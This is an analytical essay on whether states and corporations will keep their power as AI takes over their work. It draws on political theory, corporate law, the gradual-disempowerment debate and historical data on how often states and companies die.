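# Whether states and corporations keep their power as artificial intelligence transforms society

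## What is being claimed about states, corporations and AI?

States and corporations hold most of the organised power in the modern world. A state is the lasting organisation that makes law for a territory and claims the sole right to use force there. A corporation is a legal person that owns assets, signs contracts in its own name, and continues to exist when its owners and staff change. Until recently both did nearly everything through people, from soldiers and tax clerks to engineers and sales staff. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do a growing part of that work, and writers disagree about what will happen to states and corporations as it does more.

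Some expect today's states and corporations to remain the strongest actors through even radical change, because they already command force, law, money and organisation. Others reply that a state is only citizens, officials and soldiers cooperating, that a company is only investors, managers and workers cooperating, and that these institutions depend on the support of voters and shareholders. Both positions can be true, because a state could consist only of its people and still be extremely hard to dislodge.

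### What a state and a corporation can do

A state can use force, make law and collect tax, and each of these powers supports the others. Taxes fund the police and the army, courts rely on force to carry out their rulings, and the law sets out in advance what people owe. The government of the day runs the state but is distinct from it. When a British prime minister loses an election, the army, the treaties and the national debt pass to the next government.

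A corporation's abilities come from law. As Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006) describe it, the law lets a firm hold assets and make contracts as an entity distinct from its owners and managers. If a shareholder in a haulage company goes bankrupt, the shareholder's creditors can take the shares but not the company's lorries. Limited liability protects the shareholder's house from the company's creditors if the company goes bankrupt, though they can take the lorries. When a shareholder dies, the heirs inherit the shares and the company's contracts remain in force.

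Ian Bremmer, who founded the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argues in GZERO Media's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* that corporations are creations of the state and rest on legal and monetary frameworks that only modern states provide. So a corporation's ability to keep its power depends partly on a state enforcing those frameworks.

### The case that they will stay strong

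Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) excerpts a magazine column in which Stephen Walt, a Harvard professor of international relations, argues that states have staying power. The number of independent states has grown steadily since 1945, because national and ethnic groups keep wanting the security and autonomy that self-government brings. In an emergency, people turn to their government, not to the head of Apple. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not buy the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales. And when states go to war, citizens in nearly every country still go and fight.

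Walt was answering people who thought technology companies would displace states, and their view has some merit. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer points out that technology companies now control cloud systems, data centres and satellites on which governments rely. According to *Between retreat and return*, a post on the European University Institute's EUIdeas blog, governments have noticed this trend and are trying to reverse it. Bremmer expects neither side to win outright. In the United States a handful of firms have great influence over public policy, while in China the firms serve the Communist Party. This dispute is about how established organisations will divide power among themselves, and it assumes that they will be the ones dividing it.

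Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at an AI lab, extends the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that the US government will take charge of building it by 2027 or 2028, probably through something like its contracts with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than outright nationalisation. He argues that governments seem inactive until a threat is close, and then act with great force. In the spring of 2020, for example, the United States shut down within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of national income to deal with Covid. He also argues that constitutions, courts and democratic norms have a better track record than the special governance structures of AI labs, since they have held for hundreds of years while the labs' structures collapsed the first time they were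 tested.

The forecast runs until 2028, so it is still open. The track record is evidence, but it comes from a time when states could do nothing without the cooperation of large numbers of people. Aschenbrenner's own list of checks on government includes generals who refuse illegal orders. That check works only as long as using force requires generals and soldiers who might refuse.

### The case that they are only people

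The best-known version of the opposing view comes from economics. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling defined the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals. Gindis (2020) traces the history of this idea in *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition*. Jensen later summarised it as "firms don't act, only individuals act". The two economists therefore thought it was misleading to ask whether a firm has a social responsibility. Gindis shows that the definition was also part of an American political argument. Jensen and Meckling were answering activists and politicians who, as they saw it, imagined they could impose costs on corporations without hurting any actual person.

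States also depend on people to act. A minister can sign an arrest order, but someone has to read it, drive to the house and make the arrest. Whether an organisation counts as an agent with aims of its own is a separate philosophical question, but even if it does, it cannot act on those aims without staff.

People also have legal ways to influence states and corporations. Citizens of a democracy can vote governments out. In the US state of Delaware, according to Open Casebook, shareholders elect a corporation's board, with one vote per share by default. The board, rather than the shareholders, formally manages the corporation, mostly by appointing the chief executive and other top managers. It can also decide whether to pay shareholders any of the profits.

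### Survival, power and answerability

Power here means the ability to get results that others would otherwise prevent. Bremmer gives an example from the war in Ukraine, in which a supplier limited what a government at war could do. Elon Musk's company SpaceX had kept the country online with its Starlink satellites. When Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea to guide a drone attack on Russian ships, Musk refused, and by Bremmer's account even the Pentagon could not change the decision.

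Resilience is a different quality: the ability to absorb a shock, adapt and keep functioning. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure how well a country could withstand harm from AI. They draw on earlier research that splits resilience into separate capacities:

- Coping is the short-term capacity to absorb a disruption and recover. After a cyberattack, officials track the incident and patch their systems.
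- Adapting means planning for later threats and adjusting to them, for instance by training more security specialists.
- Transforming changes the structure itself. A government might hand much of its cyber defence to AI.

Coping preserves an existing structure, and Gandhi and colleagues note that this can conflict with the other two, which may require giving that structure up. A tax office that copes with AI is still full of clerks, but one that transforms may have very few, and it is not obvious whether the same institution has then survived or a new one has taken its name. When Gandhi and colleagues tried their framework on Australia, they found it hard to judge whether the country's resilience was adequate, because nobody had defined what adequate would be.

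An organisation can survive, stay powerful, and stay answerable to people, meaning that people outside its leadership can call the leaders to account and replace them. Any one of these can happen without the other two. Somalia kept its legal existence and its membership of the United Nations after its central government collapsed in 1991, though for years no national government could tax the country, police it or hold elections. Enron, an American energy company, had enough power to help drive up California's electricity prices in 2000 and 2001, while its managers hid its debts from shareholders. It went bankrupt in December 2001. Newfoundland was a self-governing dominion whose elected legislature voted in 1933 to give up self-government because it could not pay the country's debts. The dominion never regained self-government, and in 1948 its voters chose to join Canada.

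"Institutions will outlast AI" could predict any of these outcomes. Walt's evidence is mostly about survival and power. Most people who find the forecast comforting probably also hope that institutions will stay answerable.

### What follows from depending on people

As of December 2026, AI models carry out long tasks as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, and do a growing share of the research there. Alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend, is still imperfect. No state or large corporation runs without human staff, but much of the work in ministries and head offices is reading, writing, analysis and programming, which AI does well.

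So what follows from the fact that states and corporations depend on people? Writers draw three conclusions from it, and they don't fit together.

Even if states and corporations are only people, it doesn't follow that they are fragile. They would stop working if enough people stopped turning up, paying or obeying, but cooperation among millions is hard to stop. A clerk who resigns alone loses a salary and changes nothing, and a taxpayer who refuses alone to pay changes nothing either. Jensen and Meckling leaned towards the view that corporations are fragile. Gindis reports that in the late 1970s and early 1980s they told the business community that corporations were unlikely to survive further burdens of regulation. Corporations did survive, which is a reason to be wary of predicting collapse, although it wasn't a clean test because American governments loosened many rules in those years.

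Others find the dependence reassuring. Under the post *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a reader asked Jan Kulveit roughly why a company that acts only through people, and on behalf of its shareholders, would do anything ruinous to them. Kulveit researches gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. Jensen and Meckling's own theory provides part of the answer. Managers' interests differ from shareholders', which creates what they called agency cost. This includes what owners spend on watching managers, what managers spend on proving themselves trustworthy, and the losses that remain. They thought contracts and the threat of takeover could reduce this cost but never eliminate it. A company can also ruin people who own no shares without harming its shareholders.

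Kulveit's post gives another reason for doubt. Even if everyone has a personal AI that is loyal to them, companies and governments will have AI too, and probably more of it. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are human and a clever opponent can outthink them. Once AI does the thinking on both sides, the result may depend on how much computing each side can buy. Kulveit acknowledges that there is no good theory of how AIs of unequal strength would bargain, and that experiments on it have lacked funding. Kulveit's best guess is that people would need something like a state devoted to empowering its citizens, and that personal AI would help only slightly.

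The remaining conclusion is that states and corporations will change character when they no longer depend on humans. A contributor to the online discussion *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?* argued that states and corporations have no incentive to get rid of humans because they rely on them, but that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do the full range of human mental work, would remove that reliance. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine likewise argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that powerful actors would then have incentives to break the modern social contract. On this view, a state or corporation can survive and grow stronger while losing its accountability.

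This is the most worrying of the three, and it assumes that organisations treat people decently because they need them. That is clearly only part of the reason. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they no longer need, partly because pensioners vote. But need may play a part in this spending too, since today's workers expect pensions of their own and the state still needs those workers.

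### Formal control and practical dependence

The pensioners' vote is an example of formal control, the legal right to direct an organisation or replace its leaders. Practical dependence is an organisation's need for people's work, taxes, purchases or obedience. Either can exist without the other.

British voters in 1990 had formal control over their government, which they could remove at the next general election. They had no legal right to refuse the poll tax, a new flat-rate local tax, but millions still failed to pay it. Protests and a revolt in the governing party added to the pressure, and in 1991, before the next general election, the government announced that it would scrap the tax. The state needed the money and relied on most people to pay without resistance.

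In November 2023, the AI company OpenAI's practical dependence on its employees overrode its board's formal control. The board of the non-profit that governed the company used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors behind the dismissal had left the board. This is presumably the collapse that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

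If AI had been doing the work of those 700 people, their letter would have carried no threat, and the board would have had a much better chance of making its decision stick. Similarly, a government that drew its revenue from automated industry could ignore a tax strike. In both cases the legal rights stay the same, but workers and taxpayers lose their informal veto. That could even make formal control more effective, because an AI system that reliably followed lawful orders would leave officials and managers less room to stall. But this would help only the people who hold the legal rights, and in a company the votes belong to the shareholders. Those people would also rely on whoever enforces their rights. A losing government hands over power because officials, police and soldiers would stop obeying it if it refused. If machines did those jobs, the handover would depend on whose orders the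 machines followed.

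## Do states and corporations have a life apart from their people?

The idea that a state is more than its people is much older than AI. Thomas Hobbes, an English philosopher, opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an "Artificiall Man" that people build to protect themselves, bigger and stronger than any of them. He compared it to an automaton, a machine driven by springs and wheels like a watch. Hobbes had lived through the English Civil War and the Thirty Years' War, and he wanted a state that would stop people from killing each other over religion and who should rule.

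In Hobbes's account, people create the state by each agreeing with all the others to treat the decisions of one ruler or assembly as their own. When the ruler signs a treaty, the state has signed it, and every subject counts as having authorised it. Hobbes called the state an artificial person. He traced the word "person" to the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask. The actor speaks, but the audience attributes the words to the character.

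Rulers die, so the state also needs a rule about who comes next. Hobbes called the right of succession an "Artificiall Eternity of life". But he wrote in the same book that nothing mortals make can be immortal, and that subjects owe obedience only as long as the state can protect them.

### States and corporations as machines

In *The Handover*, the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman (2023) applies Hobbes's picture to the present. He argues that states and corporations are powerful artificial decision-makers that people have lived with for centuries. AI is arriving in a world that these organisations already dominate, and their power made it possible to build AI.

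One reason for the comparison is that states and corporations can live much longer than people. They are also easy to copy, whereas before the modern period it was very hard to move a way of organising collective life from one place to another. Denmark and South Korea both became prosperous with the same basic kinds of state and company, though they have little else in common. Runciman thinks this can only be explained by accepting that such organisations work regardless of the people and places they have to work with. Hobbes likewise wanted his state to function even if the monarch was an idiot.

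In a November 2023 conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis, published as the *Lewis-Runciman transcript*, Runciman said that a person with a brilliant idea and no company will take over nothing but a shed. His example was Jeff Bezos, who didn't invent selling books by post but was a genius at building a company that could do it on a huge scale. Runciman thinks states still have two things that even the strongest companies lack, an army and a currency. When Mark Zuckerberg proposed a currency called Libra, the US Treasury blocked it. Runciman also cited OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman as a case of structure beating talent, but days later the staff got Altman back.

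Runciman heavily qualifies the comparison. He calls the state an artificial agent because it can act on a scale that no individual could manage. But he doesn't think it is really a robot, because nobody can see or touch it, or an AI. Hobbes never credited the state with an intelligence of its own, and he thought groups were usually stupider than the individuals in them. Runciman also accepts that every state and corporation must die eventually, and that so far none has entirely escaped its human origins and make-up.

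In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of Runciman's book, Smith concludes from the book that states and corporations will be the best means of restraining AI, but doubts that they are in good enough condition to do it. Their poor condition would be a problem even if Runciman were right about everything else. His evidence shows that an organisation can do without any particular person, but an organisation that runs smoothly whoever is in charge will also run smoothly under bad leaders. It is much weaker evidence on whether the organisation has aims of its own.

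### How a group can reach a conclusion its members reject

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations, which they call group agents, have aims and judgements of their own. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* sets three conditions for being an agent of any kind: a representation of how things are, a goal for how they should be, and the capacity to act on the goal in light of the representation. Someone who wants tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street at one moment don't, but a company with a sales forecast, a profit target and a factory that it can expand or close apparently does.

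List and Pettit use a case where a group's judgement differs from those of its members to answer sceptics who say that a company's forecast is just what its managers believe. They found the case in legal scholarship, where Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed an oddity in how courts vote. Pettit calls the general version the discursive dilemma.

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes a panel of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. The law makes the defendant liable only if two things are true: the defendant's negligence caused the injury, and the defendant had a duty of care towards the injured person. The judges vote like this:

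| | Did negligence cause the harm? | Was there a duty of care? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No judge has made a mistake in logic. A and B each think a different condition fails, so each finds the defendant not liable. But the panel finds, by two votes to one on each question, that negligence caused the harm and that there was a duty of care. Under the law, those findings make the defendant liable. If the panel votes directly on liability, the defendant pays nothing. If it votes on the conditions and then applies the law, the defendant has to pay, even though most of the judges think the defendant is not liable.

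This happens because different majorities support the two conditions. A and C agree about the cause, while B and C agree about the duty. Only C belongs to both majorities, so the conclusion gets one vote out of three and fails.

When a decision depends on three conditions, a group can even commit itself to something that every member opposes. Pettit imagines three employees who own their firm and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee thinks a different one of these conditions is not met, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But a majority of two to one thinks each condition is met, so if the chair takes a vote on each and derives the decision from the results, the firm is committed to the sacrifice.

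The obvious fix is to vote only on conclusions. Pettit's answer is that this fails over time, because old decisions become the premises of new ones. Suppose a political party votes in March against raising taxes and in June for more defence spending. In September it has to decide about its other spending. If it can't borrow, it has to cut. Yet a majority may vote to spend more, even if every member's own views add up:

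- A opposes a tax rise and wants more for defence and less for everything else.
- B opposes a tax rise and wants less for defence and more for everything else.
- C wants to raise taxes and spend more on both.

Two out of three party members oppose the tax rise, two out of three want more spending on defence, and two out of three want more spending on everything else. A party that adopted all three positions would be promising the impossible, and Pettit says it would become a laughing stock. It can drop an old commitment now and then, but if it wants its supporters and everyone else to take it seriously, it will often have to let earlier decisions override what most members want today.

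This is what Pettit means by a group with a mind of its own. Anyone who knew all the members' judgements and the procedure they were willing to follow could work out the group's judgement, but not by counting what members think about the question at hand. Pettit concedes that groups have no perception or memory of their own and hold views only on the narrow range of matters they exist to deal with.

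The argument is sound, but members can often get round the procedure. If the employee who thinks the danger is serious but the protection is useless sees how the chair is counting, that employee can defeat the proposal by voting dishonestly that the danger isn't serious. So the group's decision will keep differing from its members' views only while people vote honestly or fail to see what their votes will lead to. Judges find it harder to vote dishonestly because they have to publish reasons, and people who joined after the binding decision can't do it at all.

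Some evidence also suggests that the gap matters less in practice than in theory. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test, using court precedents. If a court had a mind of its own, premises it stated with the support of only a minority of its judges should carry as much weight in later cases as reasoning that most of them supported. The study found no such separation between the attitudes of the court and those of its judges. One test doesn't settle the matter, but scholars first noticed the dilemma in courts, so a negative result there is a problem for the theory.

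### The view that it is all shorthand

The main rival to List and Pettit's view is the fiction theory, according to which talk about what an organisation thinks or wants is shorthand for talk about individuals. Pettit quotes two of its defenders. The philosopher Anthony Quinton wrote in the 1970s that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most industrial workers are. John Austin, a nineteenth-century legal theorist, held that a group is a subject "only by figment, and for the sake of brevity of discussion". Jensen and Meckling apply the same idea to the firm, which they describe as a nexus of contracts.

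Quinton's version can't explain the panel of judges, which can find a defendant liable when most of its members don't. A more careful version can, because it holds that a group's view is whatever its rules produce from its members' votes. On this version, there are still only people and rules. Pettit could accept nearly all of that. The remaining dispute is whether people organised by rules should count as an agent in addition to the people themselves.

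List thinks they do, and he argues by analogy with science. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they can't explain certain phenomena without them. Economists explain what firms do by treating each firm as a single agent that maximises profit, and scholars of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. If our best explanations can't do without group agents, List argues, we have provisional grounds for thinking they are real. He doesn't extend this to every kind of cooperation, and regards workers on strike, for example, as just individuals acting together.

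List's argument is weakest in claiming that we can't do without treating organisations as agents. We can usually predict whether a supermarket chain will match a rival's price cut by treating the chain as one agent. But to explain why Enron hid its debts, we have to know which managers gained by it, and the explanation no longer treats the company as a single agent. Jensen and Meckling's theory of agency costs is about what you miss if you look only at the firm. List has shown that treating organisations as agents is often the best way to predict them, but it doesn't follow that the people inside can be ignored. The philosophical debate continued in June 2026, when Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* contrasted List and Pettit's theory with Michael Tomasello's experimental research on how human cooperation evolved.

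The dispute affects how blame is assigned. List describes the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. List thinks individuals are responsible for what a company does only if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation that did it, and their combined blame may fall short of the harm. He would also hold the company responsible, through its assets or its licence to operate. Someone who thinks the company is only its people has to find enough guilty individuals or accept that part of the harm is nobody's fault. But blaming the company can protect its managers, particularly if the shareholders pay the fine.

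### What the law decided about a boot company

Courts had to rule on the question before philosophers agreed on an answer. The leading English case is *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*, decided by the House of Lords in 1897. Aron Salomon had made boots in Whitechapel, east London, for over thirty years. In 1892, when his sons were pressing him for a share in the business, he sold it to a new company for more than £39,000, a price that one of the judges called extravagant. The law required seven shareholders. Salomon ended up with 20,001 shares, and his wife, a daughter and four sons held one each. He took £10,000 of the price in debentures, loans that in this case gave the lender first claim on the company's assets.

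Then a slump and a series of strikes hit the boot trade, and the company failed. Once it had repaid an outside lender, about £1,055 remained. Salomon claimed this money under his debentures. That left nothing for the ordinary creditors, whom the company owed £7,733.

The trial judge decided that the company was just Salomon under another name and that he had to pay its debts. The Court of Appeal also ruled against him, calling the arrangement a scheme that defeated the purpose of the Companies Act. The House of Lords reversed both decisions. Lord Halsbury reasoned that either the company was a legal entity or it wasn't. If it was, the business belonged to the company and not to Salomon. Lord Macnaghten said that a company is "at law a different person altogether" from the people who set it up, even if the same people go on managing it and taking the profits.

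This settled who owed the money and made clear that a company is just as separate in law when one person controls it. But the judges didn't ask whether the company had a mind, and Lord Halsbury said his only guide was the wording of the statute. The boot company had legal personality without any independent will, since Salomon had 20,001 votes against six and could not lose a shareholders' vote. Conversely, an English club that has never incorporated can debate, decide and stick to its decisions for a century without being a legal person.

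A later case, *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v The Securities Commission Co* (1995), goes further towards the fiction theory. An investment manager had bought a large stake in a New Zealand company without telling his own firm's board, and the court had to decide whether the firm "knew" about the stake and should have disclosed it. The court held that the firm did know, because the manager's knowledge counted as its own. Lord Hoffmann wrote that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only rules that determine whose acts count as the company's. According to a lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018), this displaced an older doctrine under which judges looked for a company's "directing mind and will".

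Lord Hoffmann's rules determine whose acts count as a company's. If nobody in the company does anything, the court has no act to attribute to it, unless the rules also cover what its machines do.

### Outlasting, overruling and running without people

So there are at least three things that people might mean when they say an organisation has a life apart from its people:

- It can outlast them. Every member leaves or dies, and the organisation carries on with others.
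- It can overrule them. The organisation acts against what most of its members want.
- It can run without them. Nobody works in it or directs it at all.

Hobbes's rule of succession and Runciman's point about durability support the claim that organisations can outlast their members. So does the *Salomon* decision, because a company that is a separate legal person doesn't end when its shareholders die. But none of these shows that an organisation can overrule its members. Salomon's company could have lasted a century after his death without ever having acted against his wishes.

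List and Pettit's argument shows that an organisation can overrule its members as long as enough of them follow the procedure, but not that the organisation will last. For example, a panel of judges can reach a verdict that most of them reject and then disband immediately afterwards.

An organisation could do both of these things and still need people to run it. An orchestra may replace every player over forty years, but it has to find new ones and can't give a concert without any. Overruling members also takes people, since the employees' pay sacrifice happens only if somebody changes the payroll and the three of them put up with it. Pettit says that a group can't exist without members and can act only through them. He also thinks that each member always decides, as an individual, whether to do what the group requires or to follow their own interests. The poll tax failed because it depended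 on people's decisions in the same way.

List points out that a group agent can't act unless some of its members act, while an AI system, once running, may need little or no human input. But his theory leaves room for organisations to become more like AI. He holds that agency doesn't depend on what the agent is made of, and he describes group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware instead of electronics. If he is right, nothing in the concept of an organisation rules out replacing its people with machines, one job at a time, the prospect that worries Kulveit. Whether anyone could do it depends on what machines can do, who supplies and repairs them, and what the law allows.

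Even partial automation would weaken the members' informal veto. If the employees' payroll software applied the chair's count automatically, the pay cut would take effect unless somebody stopped it, whereas before it required somebody to carry it out.

### AI as a fourth actor

If organisations can be agents, perhaps AI systems should also count as powerful actors in their own right. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose in *The Digital Gorilla* that some of them be counted as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. They think lawmakers are wrong to treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, because each analogy leads to different rules and none covers the power that AI systems now have.

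Their claim is about function, so they don't assume that AI is conscious or deserves legal personhood. By their test, something is an actor if others have to organise their behaviour around what it does, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and can't easily bypass or override it. They argue that people came to treat states and corporations as actors for similar practical reasons. A market fails the test because it has no boundaries and nobody can trace a decision back to it. A bank's fraud-detection system can pass, since a customer whose account it freezes has to deal with the result.

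Such a system can outlast the people around it to some extent. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that organisations redesign their procedures around an AI system and train staff to work with it, which makes it hard to remove and shapes whatever replaces it. But their own examples include systems that disappeared quickly while the institutions using them survived. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that had marked down CVs containing the word "women's". In 2020 the British government cancelled exams and used an algorithm to set pupils' grades, then dropped it within days of the results. As the proposal acknowledges, companies and governments can explain themselves, reform and win back trust, while an AI system that has lost people's trust can regain it only if humans outside the system step in.

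The exam algorithm also went against people's wishes, producing grades that pupils, teachers and eventually ministers didn't want, until the ministers overruled it. By the proposal's own test, something a government can discard in a few days is barely an actor. The better candidates are systems that nobody can switch off without stopping the payments or deliveries that depend on them.

AI has the strongest claim to running without people, at least from one decision to the next. A fraud-detection system can freeze an account before any employee looks at it. Still, the bank owns the system, engineers maintain it, and the freeze has force because people treat it as an act of the bank.

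The test therefore measures how much others depend on a system, not how independent the system is. A city's traffic lights nearly pass it. Drivers plan around them, treat a red light as an order and can't easily avoid them, yet nobody thinks the lights have a life apart from the highways department. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would probably reply that traffic lights lack other features on their list, such as decision-making that even the designers can't fully interpret. That's fair, but a system can be hard to interpret without being independent. Their map is useful for seeing where decisions now happen. It would do harm if it led a court or regulator to overlook the bank behind the software, because a customer with a frozen account needs someone to complain to and, if necessary, sue.

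An AI system on its own usually has no property, no contracts and no legal existence that continues after its owner switches it off. A company has all of these but has always needed staff. If a company used AI for most of its work, it could outlast its people, overrule them and, increasingly, run without them. Runciman raises a similar possibility when he asks what would happen if states, corporations and AIs began to cooperate and left human beings out.

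## How have states and corporations fared in earlier upheavals?

States and companies have survived industrialisation, two world wars, the end of the European empires and the arrival of the internet. People who expect them to survive AI as well often cite this record, but survival can mean three different things. The form can survive, meaning that states and companies of some kind still exist. A particular organisation can survive, such as Portugal or Unilever. Or an organisation can keep its rank as the strongest state or the largest company of its day.

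Austria-Hungary was a great power in 1914 and had ceased to exist by the end of 1918, but other states, several of them new, took over all its territory. Britain came through both world wars with its parliament, courts and civil service intact, but lost its place as the leading world power. The state as a form of organisation has survived far better than particular states or their positions of power. How often particular organisations have survived depends a great deal on what counts as an ending.

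### How often states die

In *The Return of Conquest?*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022) counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died about once every three years, although there were only about a third as many states as there are now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently, including Korea, which Japan annexed early in the twentieth century.

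Violent state deaths became rare after 1945. Fazal counts North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975, and also the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, even though the United States didn't want the territory and the borders stayed the same. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, and they were more likely to if nationalists resisted the conqueror.

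*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) found only a tenuous statistical link between a state's power and its survival. A state's location was a better predictor. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first. Poland was in this position in the eighteenth century, when Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it up.

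Fazal explains the change after 1945 mainly by a norm against conquest, which the United States backed and helped write into the UN Charter. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers more frightening, and trade let countries buy resources they might once have seized. If Fazal is right, many modern states owe their survival less to their own strength than to an understanding among other states, and that understanding can break down. After three years of full-scale war in Ukraine, Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, described the norm as crumbling.

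The norm has also kept some very weak states alive. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to defend the country's borders.

The death rate of states depends on the definition used. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, counts many more deaths than Fazal by including any state-like body that controls a populated territory, whether or not other countries recognise it. Somalia died in 1991 on Lemke's definition but not on Fazal's, since no other state took over its foreign policy. The Soviet Union clearly ended in the same year, but its break-up fits Fazal's definition badly for the same reason. Lemke, like Fazal, finds that a state's strength is unrelated to whether it dies, so that result doesn't seem to depend on the definition.

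### Whether old states are safer

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) studied premodern states using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to work out how the risk of death changes with age. It found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries after its founding and then levelled off. This pattern gives no reason to expect a state to survive AI just because it has already lasted a long time.

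Luke Kemp, a member of the team, writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that their dataset covers 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800, and that a separate database of 291 political units showed the same pattern of ageing. The pattern also held when the team left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families quarrel over the succession. An earlier study of only 42 empires had found no ageing.

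These endings are defined much more loosely than Fazal's. The dates in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) follow the periods that historians generally accept. An entry can end with the collapse of a whole society, with a coup that replaces one Chinese dynasty with another, or with Rome's change from a republic to an empire. Rome's legions and tax collectors carried on under the emperors, while its elections gradually lost their meaning. Anyone who cares about answerability would call that change a real ending, but Fazal's definition, which is based on foreign policy, doesn't count it. Chile was the same state before and after the 1973 coup by Fazal's definition.

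Some of the dates are also debatable, so the team used both early and late estimates. The end of the Byzantine Empire, for example, can be dated to 1204, when crusaders sacked Constantinople and divided its lands, or to 1453, when the city fell to the Ottomans. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the dataset, also offers a stricter version in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

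The study does not show that the United States, which turned 250 in 2026, is overdue for collapse. According to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), the team left out the most recent states partly because they still exist and partly because modern states work in a fundamentally different way. In the premodern record, however, a state that had lasted 150 years was in more danger than a new one, which undermines the idea that great age is itself a sign of strength.

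### How long companies last

Companies disappear much faster. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. The paper counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped reporting them. It typically took about ten years for half of a group of companies to disappear.

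Their estimates range from 7 to 12 years, depending mostly on how they count companies that were still alive in 2009. Counting only companies that were born and died within the sixty years leaves out the long-lived ones and gives an estimate of 7 years. The higher estimates include the survivors, for which the database has only a minimum age.

A listed company's risk of disappearing hardly changed with age, although it was somewhat lower in the first few years. A company listed for forty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for ten. Because the risk was roughly constant, a half-life of ten years means that about a quarter of companies remain after twenty years and one in eight after thirty.

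Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports on a study that followed 1,513 British companies from 1948 to 2018. With a half-life of ten years, about one company in 128 should have survived, or 12 in all, but 19 did. The rule slightly underestimates survival here, partly because controls on takeovers kept more companies going just after the war.

States have survived much better than listed companies. A third as many states as today's nearly 200 would be about 65. If one of those died every three years, each state's risk was about one in 200 a year, compared with one in 15 for a listed company. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 states and 1,000 listed companies if those risks stayed constant.

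| Years | Listed companies left | States left, at the 1816–1945 death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 950 |
| 30 | 125 | 860 |
| 70 | 8 | 700 |
| 100 | 1 | 600 |

The column for states is a rough calculation from Fazal's averages, and it describes the dangerous period. Since 1945 states have done better still.

But the comparison is unfair to companies, because most of them didn't fail. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the disappearances that Daepp and colleagues counted, while bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for only 8%. In the British study, 83% of the disappearances were takeovers. When the American company Kraft bought Cadbury in 2010, Cadbury's shares stopped trading on the London stock market, but its Bournville factory went on making chocolate, under owners and managers who could close or move any part of the business.

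Much of the gap in survival between states and companies therefore comes from the rules on takeovers. A buyer can usually acquire a listed company by offering shareholders enough money, and the law helps to complete the deal. International law forbids one state to take over another by force. Before 1945 that rule was weak or absent, and states ceased to exist much more often. British companies likewise survived longer while the government restricted takeovers.

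Companies that survive can still become less important. Eight of the 19 British survivors grew more slowly than the economy over the seventy years. Others changed their business. Marks and Spencer, for example, sold everyday clothing in 1948 but got 60% of its turnover from food by 2018, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Size offered some protection, since most of the survivors were already large in 1948 and large companies are harder to buy. In the American data, companies that were bigger when they first appeared also tended to last longer.

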